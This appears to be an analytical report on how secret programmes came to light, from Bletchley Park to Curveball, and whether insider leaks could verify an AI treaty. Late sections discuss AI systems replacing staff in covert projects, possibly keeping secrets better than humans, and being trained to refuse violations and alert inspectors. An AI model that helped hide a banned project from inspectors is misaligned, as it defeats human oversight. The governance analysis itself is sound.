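During the Second World War, British codebreakers at Bletchley Park read German messages enciphered on machines such as Enigma. They called the resulting intelligence Ultra. Around 10,000 people worked at the site and its outstations at their peak, according to Bletchley Park's exhibit on Google Arts & Culture, but the public did not learn of Ultra until the 1970s.

Grimes's lower rate gives a secret kept by 10,000 people a 69 per cent chance of exposure between 1945 and 1974, so its survival would have been somewhat lucky. The higher rate gives a 60 per cent chance in the first year alone and makes 29 years of silence practically impossible. Aldrich (2004) writes in *Policing the Past* that tens of thousands of people had to keep quiet about Ultra and wartime deception. If the true number was 30,000, even the lower rate implies a 96 per cent chance of exposure. Allowing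 for deaths would lower all these percentages somewhat, but Bletchley's staff still kept their secret at least as well as any group in Grimes's paper.

British officials did not expect silence alone to protect the Ultra secret, because historians who compared British and German records would notice how quickly the Allies had reacted to German moves. In July 1945 the committee that oversaw British intelligence warned that the existence of such information should "NEVER be disclosed". The government told its official historians about Ultra but ordered them not to reveal it in their work. It also screened memoirs. Winston Churchill agreed to paraphrase telegrams in his history of the war, since the exact wording could have helped the Soviet Union to break British ciphers. When Donald McLachlan wrote a book on naval intelligence in 1968, he had to remove every reference to Ultra, and asterisks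 marked the gaps.

The codebreakers had reasons to stay quiet. Most of them believed in the cause they had worked for, and officials told them that the methods might be needed against future enemies. Whitehurst, by contrast, thought that his colleagues' work was sending innocent people to prison, so it makes little sense to use the same p for both groups.

The secret came out before 1974, but few people noticed. In 1967 a Polish book described the breaking of Enigma, but Aldrich says readers largely ignored it. A French book supported its account in 1973. From the late 1960s the British government was planning to release some codebreaking records. It also commissioned an official history of wartime intelligence, partly to restore the reputation of its intelligence services after the Soviet agent Kim Philby had embarrassed them. In spring 1974, according to *Ultra revelations*, a chapter on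 the history of computing, officials relaxed their ban on mentioning Ultra, and Frederick Winterbotham published *The Ultra Secret*. He wrote from memory, and *Review Ultra Secret Winterbotham*, a review reproduced on the CIA's website, called the book "a prolific source of misinformation".

The government helped end the secrecy, so 29 years is not a reliable measure of how long the staff could have kept the secret. The British public knew nothing of Ultra for three decades, but the Soviet government knew of it almost from the start. John Cairncross, who worked at Bletchley Park, passed decrypted German messages to the Soviet Union during the war.

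### The F-117

The American F-117, an attack aircraft designed to avoid detection by radar, stayed secret for less time. The Air Force decided to develop it in December 1978, according to the Air & Space Forces Association's *The Black Jet* (1990), and the Pentagon acknowledged it in November 1988. By then about 2,500 people worked at its base near Tonopah, Nevada. For a group of that size over ten years, Grimes's lower rate gives a 10 per cent chance of exposure and his higher rate gives 99 per cent.

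The Air & Space Forces Association's *The Secret Doings at Tonopah* (1993) describes how the Air Force hid the F-117 stealth fighter. Pilots flew it only at night and trained by day in an old attack jet, the A-7, which gave the unit a cover story. Chartered airliners took staff to the base on Mondays and brought them home on Fridays. For five years, the wife of Al Whitley, the first operational pilot to fly the plane, knew only that he was away during the week.

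An F-117 crashed on take-off in 1982 without revealing the programme. In July 1986 another crashed near Bakersfield, California, well away from the base, and the Air Force closed off the site and refused to identify the aircraft. Soon afterwards the Washington Post quoted unnamed defence sources as saying that about 50 stealth aircraft were ready for combat, roughly twice the real number. Within days the Sacramento Bee described the base. A second F-117 crashed in October 1987. When an A-7 crashed shortly after that, reporters found that its pilot belonged to the same unit as the man killed near Bakersfield, and experts worked out what the A-7s were for.

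The Pentagon decided it could no longer justify the cost of hiding something so widely discussed. People inside the defence establishment had talked, but the crashes gave reporters a reason to ask. Grimes excluded such outside discoveries from his formula, although he acknowledged that they would make exposure more likely. A programme that has to test large machines in the open runs a risk of discovery that a codebreaking office does not.

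### Do secrets now last less long?

American rules generally require agencies to declassify documents after 25 years unless an exemption applies. In 2015 Peter Swire, who had served on the panel that reviewed American surveillance after Snowden's leak, argued in Just Security's *The Declining Half-Life of Secrets* that many intelligence secrets would no longer last that long.

Computers make secrets easier to copy, publish and piece together. Daniel Ellsberg needed a newspaper to print the Pentagon Papers, but a leaker can now put files online without one. Amateur astronomers share observations of spy satellites, and contractors list the names of classified programmes on LinkedIn when they look for work.

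Swire also thinks that the people who run these systems have become less loyal to the agencies. Nobody he spoke to in the intelligence services considered Snowden a whistleblower, but an executive at a large Silicon Valley company told him that more than 90 per cent of its staff did. That figure is a guess about one company, and people who consider Snowden a whistleblower would not necessarily risk prison to do what he did.

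Swire's last reason is that the way agencies spy has changed. During the Cold War, agencies mostly listened from outside Soviet territory to communication systems that ordinary Americans did not use, and a few trusted telephone companies helped them. Their targets now use the same phones and software as everyone else, so more people have a reason to object. Agencies also break into computers, which leaves traces, and they depend on many more companies. Swire concludes that officials should consider how every secret operation would look on a newspaper's front page.

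The known cases seem to fit his argument. SHAMROCK, which collected telegrams, stayed secret for 30 years, PRISM for about six years, and the reported use of Claude in Caracas for six weeks. But recent programmes have had less time to stay hidden. One that began in 2016 and came to light in 2026 can have been secret for ten years at most, and the comparison omits programmes that are still secret. More recent secrets would therefore seem to last less time even if programmes stayed hidden as long as they used to.

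Some secrets came out unusually quickly or slowly. The American sensor network in Laos became public in 1970, after less than three years, while Maven's use at a base in Somalia stayed secret for more than eight. Swire's reasons apply most strongly to surveillance that affects the public and involves many companies, and less to software on a closed military network.

### How secret weapons programmes came to light

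A rival government can learn a secret long before the public does. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, stayed hidden from most Americans until the United States bombed Hiroshima in August 1945. Soviet spies had already penetrated it by then. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, a study of the atomic spies, estimates that they obtained about 10,000 pages of technical material. Five days after the bombing, the government published its own account of the project, the Smyth Report, partly to limit what journalists and tens of thousands of former employees might otherwise disclose.

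In Israel's case, other governments knew much of the secret before the public had proof. American officials had known since 1960 that Israel was building a reactor at Dimona, and by the 1970s they believed that it had nuclear weapons. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician who had worked at Dimona, gave the Sunday Times about 60 photographs taken inside the plant. Nuclear scientists examined his evidence for the newspaper and estimated from his account of plutonium production that Israel had enough for 100 to 200 weapons, far more than most outsiders had assumed. By the time the story was published in October 1986, Israeli agents had kidnapped him in Rome. A court in Israel later sentenced him to 18 years in prison. Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, but prosecuting Vanunu for revealing secrets made his story harder to dismiss.

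The Soviet Union had a large biological weapons programme. It joined the 1972 treaty banning such weapons, then expanded its work on them behind Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian organisation founded in the early 1970s. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists believed them. Ten years later Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described the programme to its intelligence services.

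Biopreparat had tens of thousands of employees, though many did not know the purpose of their work. For 30,000 people over 15 years, Grimes's lower rate gives an 82 per cent chance of exposure, so the timing of Pasechnik's defection is consistent with that rate. But he told a government rather than a newspaper, and Britain and the United States pressed Moscow in private. Their inspectors visited several sites in 1991 but obtained no admission. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

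United Nations inspectors in Iraq traced large imports of the nutrients used to grow bacteria, and in July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents but denied putting them into weapons. That August Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraq then admitted filling bombs and missile warheads with the agents. It also led the inspectors to more than half a million pages of documents on a chicken farm, claiming that Kamel had hidden them there. Kamel's departure did as much as his testimony to expose the programme, because the government had to assume that he would tell the inspectors everything.

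Kamel also told his interviewers that Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons after the 1991 Gulf War. Before the 2003 invasion, American leaders cited his defection as proof that Iraq hid weapons but left out this statement. Searches after the invasion found no stockpiles, so he appears to have been largely right.

In August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exile group that wanted to overthrow the government, announced that Iran was building secret nuclear sites at Natanz and Arak. It described Natanz as a plant for making nuclear fuel. That December the Institute for Science and International Security, which later studied the Alabuga documents, used satellite images to identify Natanz as a uranium enrichment plant. International inspectors saw centrifuges there in February 2003. The exiles' motives and their mistake about the plant's purpose mattered little once outsiders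 could examine the site themselves. Western intelligence agencies may already have known about Natanz, and the exiles have never shown how they learned of it.

### Curveball

The false story that did the most damage came from Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, an Iraqi chemical engineer who sought asylum in Germany in 1999. He told German intelligence that Iraq was making biological weapons in laboratories mounted on trucks, and that he had worked on them. The Germans gave him the code name Curveball and passed about a hundred reports of his interviews to the American military. Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the claim about the trucks to the United Nations Security Council in February 2003 as part of the case for war.

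Al-Janabi had real technical knowledge, and Iraq had lied about biological weapons until 1995, so his story fitted what analysts already believed. But unlike Vanunu he brought no photographs, and unlike Kamel he had not run the programme. The Germans did not let American intelligence officers question him before the war, so the analysts relied on summaries. He was the only source for a hundred reports, which together could look like a large body of evidence.

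Powell cited several sources. In 2005, a presidential commission found that almost all the intelligence on the mobile laboratories had come from al-Janabi, and that American military intelligence had already judged one of the other sources a fabricator. Soviet officials had been more careful with the American bomb design. They received it from two spies, which helped persuade them that it was not a trick, according to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*.

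One part of al-Janabi's story was easy to check. He said the trucks drove in and out through one end of a particular building near Baghdad. Satellite images showed a wall blocking the way, which analysts explained as an Iraqi attempt to deceive them. A few days after Powell's speech, UN inspectors visited the building and found the wall was real. The invasion began the next month. In 2011 al-Janabi told the Guardian he had made up the story to help bring down Saddam Hussein.

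## What leaks can contribute to verifying state AI development

A government that signed a treaty limiting AI would need to know whether another signatory was running a covert project, and to check a story like al-Janabi's before acting on it. No such treaty exists, but researchers have worked out what its parties would have to verify, and most of their proposals include a role for insiders.

### What inspectors would have to establish

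*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers superintelligence, or AI much smarter than people, a threat to human survival. The treaty would ban training any model with more than 10^24 computing operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model. Training runs above 10^22 operations would need approval and monitoring. Anyone with more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025), or the equivalent, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. The treaty would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer.

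A treaty with other limits would raise much the same questions. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates the computing a state declares from the computing it does not. For declared work, inspectors have to confirm that the state trained its models as it says and that the models meet the treaty's requirements. They also have to confirm that known data centres are not doing undeclared work and that the state has no hidden data centres.

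Baker and colleagues propose six methods, each of which could in principle detect a violation without the others. Three depend on hardware: security features inside AI chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three depend on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence work.

The hardware methods could be more precise, but they are not ready. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around them until engineers solve several open problems. Accurate monitoring might also require making and installing millions of devices, one for every data-centre chip. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues think a few years of serious effort could make rules for data centres verifiable. They are much less hopeful about detailed rules for AI-enabled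 weapons, because armed forces would be very reluctant to let a rival examine the weapons.

Whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates that states could set up both in less than a year. Insiders can also report on compliance with promises too vague for a sensor to measure, such as a commitment to take safety seriously. They might also expose attempts to defeat the verification hardware. Tampering with chips takes rare skills, and one academic told Baker and colleagues that the United States has only 100 to 200 hardware-security researchers, including graduate students.

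Unlike Snowden, a treaty whistleblower would answer a narrow set of questions in private, with the inspected state's prior consent. Unauthorised leaks, which don't require that consent, could still happen alongside such a programme.

### What chip tracking and satellites miss

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking AI chips from the factory onwards rather than relying on searches for secret data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, also consider new chips the easier problem. One company, TSMC, makes almost all the most advanced ones, so inspectors could follow each chip from there to a monitored building. In the worst case, governments could halt production.

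Chips already in use are harder to trace. The research group Epoch AI has linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could probably trace much of the remainder, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is, and Epoch's public catalogue of large data centres covers only about 15 per cent of the chips.

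Satellites can reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough to run some 10,000 H100s, but detection is much less reliable below that size. This threshold comes from a single analysis of openly available images, so intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. It also applies only when nobody is trying to hide the building. A data centre at the threshold could run about 625 times as many chips as the draft treaty's limit of 16.

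Restrictions on research would be harder still to verify. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the technical innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of these innovations with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a project trying to overtake all others would probably need more chips and become easier to notice.

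Scher lists 28 ways of verifying limits on research and expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to work best against covert projects. This is an untested judgement, but it makes sense given the gaps in the other methods. For example, satellite images cannot show what a small computer room is for, but the people who work there may know.

Scher also estimates that probably tens of thousands of researchers matter to frontier AI, few enough for governments to track. He expects that making their work a crime would reduce total effort on it to between 1 and 10 per cent of the earlier level. He calls that figure speculative, and it is of little use for judging a project that a government itself had ordered, since its staff would not expect prosecution at home.

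### A safe channel for insiders

A person who wants to report a state's violation may be under surveillance, so even an encrypted message might not be safe. Baker and colleagues suggest that a treaty require each state to send relevant staff on regular visits to an office that the inspectors control. Every visit would last the same amount of time, so an informant's visit would not stand out for being longer.

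The visits would also help inspectors learn from people who don't know that anything is wrong. Each visitor would read the parts of the employer's declarations that concern their work. Suppose a company declares that a training run used 2,000 chips for a month, and an engineer who worked on it remembers 6,000. The engineer may never have heard of a banned project but can still point out the discrepancy. A representative of the monitored state would supervise the visit to protect the state's secrets, but would not be able to see the screen.

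OpenAI publicly credited 287 people with contributing to its GPT-4 model, Meta credited 529 for Llama 3, and Google DeepMind credited 1,254 for Gemini. These lists probably leave out many others who could notice a violation. A hidden data centre needs builders, maintenance staff, chip suppliers and people to handle the accounts.

Inspectors could also interview staff who do not want to report anything. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives its inspectors the right to interview people at the sites they visit. Staff who have agreed on a false story may contradict one another, but a well-prepared group may not. Polygraph tests are unlikely to settle whether staff are lying. The CIA and the NSA require them for all their staff, but scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening.

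Scher and Thiergart propose guaranteed asylum for whistleblowers to encourage reports, and Scher would extend it to their families. Scher also suggests copying the reward scheme of the SEC, the American financial regulator. The SEC gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects as a result of their information, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

Harack and colleagues doubt that whistleblower programmes could work where governments most need them. The monitored state decides who learns about a secret project. It can choose loyal people and threaten their relatives, and inspectors cannot rule out either. A state would also resist letting people with military secrets talk to foreigners. They consider an extreme version in which each participant answers only yes or no, and inspectors see only the combined result. That would protect most secrets, but a frightened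 participant could still give the wrong answer. They conclude that whistleblower programmes may be useful in open settings, such as university research in open societies, but not for armed forces or secret government projects.

Snowden and Hale both exposed secret American government programmes without a protected channel to foreign inspectors. But many people worked on those programmes, so the two cases do not show that someone in a small, carefully chosen team would talk. Harack and colleagues' more modest advice, that a treaty should not depend on personnel checks alone, is hard to dispute.

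### What silence proves

Suppose a treaty has been in force for five years and nobody has reported a covert project. How reassuring this is depends on how likely it is that someone would have reported such a project if it existed.

If a government puts the chance that a rival has a covert project at 20 per cent, and such a project has a 30 per cent chance of leaking within five years, then five years without a leak should lower the government's estimate only to about 15 per cent. In 1,000 such situations, 200 would involve a project, and 60 of those projects would leak. Of the 940 situations without a leak, 140 would still involve a project.

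If q is the chance that a real project would have leaked, the new estimate is

P = 0.2(1 − q) / (0.2(1 − q) + 0.8)

If nothing leaks, the estimate falls from 20 per cent to about 2 per cent when q is 93 per cent, but only to 19.9 per cent when q is 0.6 per cent. The table applies the formula to Grimes's two yearly leak rates per person.

| People who know | Estimate after five silent years, at 4 in a million | At 245 in a million |
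|---|---|---|
| 300 | 19.9% | 15% |
| 3,000 | 19% | 2% |
| 30,000 | 12% | 0.2% |

Depending on the assumed leak rate, an absence of leaks could be almost no evidence against the existence of a 3,000-person project or could nearly rule one out, and nobody knows what rate would apply to a secret AI project. A government could therefore justify using the higher rate if it wanted to stay in the treaty, or the lower rate if it wanted to leave.

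A formal programme would make the absence of reports more informative, because inspectors would regularly ask questions instead of waiting for someone to come forward. If the programme raised the chance of a report from 30 to 60 per cent, five years without one would lower the estimate to 9 per cent.

Combining methods also helps. Suppose that insiders have a 30 per cent chance of exposing a project and intelligence agencies have a 50 per cent chance. The chance that both miss it is 0.7 × 0.5, or 35 per cent, so if neither finds anything, the estimate falls to 8 per cent. This assumes that the two methods are independent. If the agencies depend on the same few insiders, their silence adds much less evidence.

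A lack of public reports of violations is weaker evidence of compliance than a lack of reports from any source, public or secret. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies, according to Baker and colleagues. An intelligence agency may know about a covert AI project for years and tell nobody outside its own government, so smaller countries in the treaty could be reassured by the lack of public reports while larger ones know about the project.

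### When AI does the research

Projects may soon need fewer people. AI companies are trying to automate their engineers' and researchers' work, and Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any treaty takes effect. Most AI research now requires both human experts and chips, but a covert project would need only the chips once AI can do the research unaided.

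If automation cut a secret project's staff from 300 to 30, the chance of a leak within five years would fall from 30 per cent to about 4 per cent, even at the higher of Grimes's rates. Five years without a leak would then lower a 20 per cent estimate that the project exists only to 19.4 per cent. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, an opinion post, argues that AI workers might keep a secret better than human ones, and that the public could dismiss a lone employee's warning as hype.

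Baker and colleagues expect some people to remain, including project leaders, people who build and maintain data centres, and people who oversee the AI systems. But a maintenance worker may know that a building is full of AI chips without knowing what the chips are computing. Such witnesses could help inspectors find an undeclared site, but would be less useful for checking what a declared site is used for.

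AI systems might do some of the reporting themselves. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring developers to train them to refuse to help with violations and to try to alert inspectors. People could remove that training or leave it out, but everyone involved would be another potential witness. The larger difficulty is getting the models to follow such a rule. Scher and Thiergart think developers could probably achieve this with current models after a few years of work, but that it may be extremely hard with much more capable ones.

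Scher notes that inspectors could monitor AI systems far more closely than they could monitor employees, because doing so raises fewer legal and ethical objections. But they could only monitor systems running on chips they already knew about. As AI replaces staff, verification will therefore depend more on finding chips, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect this search to fail first at small hidden sites.

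### What happens to whistleblowers

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines who reports wrongdoing and the consequences they face. Beri and Baker drew 30 cases at random from lists of well-known whistleblowers compiled by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American group that works with whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries, most often intelligence and energy.

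Between 57 and 67 per cent of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation, a range that reflects unclear cases in the published accounts. Harassment was the most common form. Employers unjustly dismissed at least a fifth of the whistleblowers, and at least four people received death threats, three of them employees of private companies. Reporting harmed the careers of about half of the whistleblowers.

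At least 26 of the 30 people appeared to have a moral motive, and at least ten also had a grudge. Money played a part in eight cases, although only four people had used a legal process that could have paid them a reward. At least 12 had doubted that anyone would act on what they reported. An office might therefore receive more tips if it visibly investigated them, regardless of the rewards it paid.

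The sample is biased in ways that matter for a treaty. It includes only people whose reports succeeded and became widely known. It omits those who saw wrongdoing and said nothing, so it can't be used to calculate how often insiders talk. The bias could raise the retaliation figure, because a dramatic dismissal helps make a case famous, or lower it, because people who expected the worst punishment may never have come forward. Almost three-quarters of the cases were American, so they are weak evidence of what would happen to a whistleblower in China or Russia.

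Only four of the 30 sought anonymity. Beri and Baker think this is mainly because anonymous cases rarely become famous, and because people under severe stress do not always protect themselves well. Two of the four later lost their anonymity: Chelsea Manning, and Reality Winner, an NSA contractor who sent a classified report to The Intercept.

### Prosecution and legal protection

Manning, Winner and Hale all went to prison. Hale pleaded guilty to one charge under the Espionage Act, and in July 2021 a federal judge sentenced him to 45 months. Winner received 63 months in 2018. A military judge gave Manning 35 years in 2013, but President Obama commuted the sentence after she had spent almost seven years in custody.

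The Espionage Act of 1917 makes no exception for disclosures in the public interest. American intelligence staff can lawfully take an urgent concern to an inspector general and, through that office, to the congressional intelligence committees, and federal law forbids reprisals against them for doing so. But this route does not allow them to give classified information to a foreign inspector. If their government had ordered the violation, they would be reporting it to officials of that same government.

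Staff at AI companies have more freedom to speak, unless their work is classified. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, bars developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against employees who report catastrophic dangers to the authorities, but it covers only those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. It would probably not protect an electrician who noticed an undeclared data centre. The federal Dodd-Frank Act also bans retaliation, but only for reports about violations of financial law. It could protect an employee who told the SEC that a company had misled its investors, but not one who reported only a breach of an AI treaty.

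Governments have occasionally invited their own staff to report secret activities. In 1973 James Schlesinger, then director of the CIA, ordered all employees to tell him about anything the agency was doing outside its legal charter. Scher cites this as a model for leaders who want to show they take a treaty seriously.

*Pentagon offers new ‘targeted legal relief’ for UAP whistleblowers* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon went further in September 2026 and waived secrecy agreements for one subject, unidentified anomalous phenomena (UAP), the official term for UFOs. Current and former officials, troops and contractors may now share what they know with representatives of PURSUE, a presidential project to collect and release UAP records. They will not face penalties for breaking their nondisclosure agreements, including those they signed to join special access programs. The waiver does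 not cover conversations with anyone else, such as journalists. Pentagon spokespeople did not say who the PURSUE representatives were or answer DefenseScoop's questions about the waiver.

An AI treaty could borrow this approach by having each government release its staff from their secrecy agreements only to discuss a named subject with a named inspectors' office. But this would be a much larger concession, because UAP witnesses talk to their own government, while AI staff would be allowed to tell foreigners that their country was cheating. Staff would also have to trust that a government willing to break the treaty would still honour the waiver.

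### Uneven, late and sometimes false

Even with good legal protection, insiders would report violations more often in some countries than in others. American secrets have come out more often than Chinese or Russian ones, so a treaty that relied on leaks could favour the more closed states. Suppose that an American project and a Chinese project each involved 3,000 people, and that Americans leaked at the higher of Grimes's rates and Chinese staff at the lower. After five years without a leak, Beijing could lower its estimate of the probability of an American violation from 20 per cent to 2 per cent, while Washington could lower its estimate for China only from 20 per cent to 19 per cent. Nobody has measured the real rates, but American negotiators would have good reason to reject a treaty that relied mainly on leaks.

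Formal interviews and visits would narrow this gap but not close it. Both countries would have to send their staff, but a state that can punish a whistleblower's relatives without facing a court or a free press can still frighten people into silence. A treaty between such states would have to rely more on chip tracking and building inspections, which depend less on what citizens dare to say.

Leaks may also come too late. Baker and colleagues define large-scale AI work as the use of thousands of chips for several months. The chance of a leak in the first six months is about 23 per cent for 3,000 people at the higher rate, and less than 4 per cent for 300 people. A state could therefore often finish training a banned model before anyone leaked it, and a later leak would not undo the training.

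In Beri and Baker's 30 cases, at least two-thirds of the witnesses made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. But half of the 30 went first to someone inside their own organisation, and where the wrongdoing was continuous and its end date is known, it typically lasted about three years. A protected channel straight to inspectors could shorten the delay after discovery. It would not help insiders discover wrongdoing sooner, but asking staff to check declarations might.

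Some reports will be false. A rival state could forge a document, an employee could misunderstand a legitimate project, or someone could invent a project to collect a reward. Suppose again that a real project has a 30 per cent chance of leaking in five years, and that a plausible false allegation appears in 10 per cent of cases, whether or not there is a project. In 1,000 cases, allegations would appear in 74 of the 200 with a project and 80 of the 800 without one. An allegation would therefore raise the estimated probability of a project from 20 per cent to 48 per cent. That probability would be a strong reason to inspect, but it is far too uncertain to justify sanctions, let alone an attack.

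Baker and colleagues propose paying a reward only after inspectors have independently confirmed the allegation. The SEC received almost 25,000 tips through its own reward scheme in the 2024 financial year and rewarded 47 people. Beri and Baker argue that false reports do little harm as long as they rarely succeed. If they often did, a company would expect punishment even when it followed the rules, and would have less reason to follow them. Similarly, a government that expected forged evidence to bring sanctions even if it complied would gain less from keeping the treaty.

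Inspectors therefore need a way to check an allegation quickly. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member state can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse. No state has yet used this power, according to Scher. A report that named a building would give a government a specific reason to demand an inspection, much as the exiles' announcement about Natanz gave outsiders a place to look. Inspectors could count the chips at an undeclared site, but they would find it much harder to check a claim that a declared laboratory had discovered a forbidden algorithm, which might exist only in a few pages of code.

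The possibility of a leak may also deter violations. Beri and Baker argue that an international whistleblower programme would make cheating less attractive by raising the chance of exposure. Suppose that a covert project is worth the same to a government whether or not it is exposed, and that exposure brings a penalty. If the chance of exposure is 30 per cent, the penalty must be more than about three times the project's value for cheating to be a net loss on average. If the chance is 0.6 per cent, it must be almost 170 times the value, which no treaty is likely to impose.

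Whether the risk of leaks deters a government depends on how loyal it believes its staff to be, and leaders who feel sure of that loyalty may ignore the risk. Leaders who take it seriously have to keep the project small and choose people for loyalty as well as skill. Both restrictions would slow the work, at least until AI systems could replace the people who were excluded.
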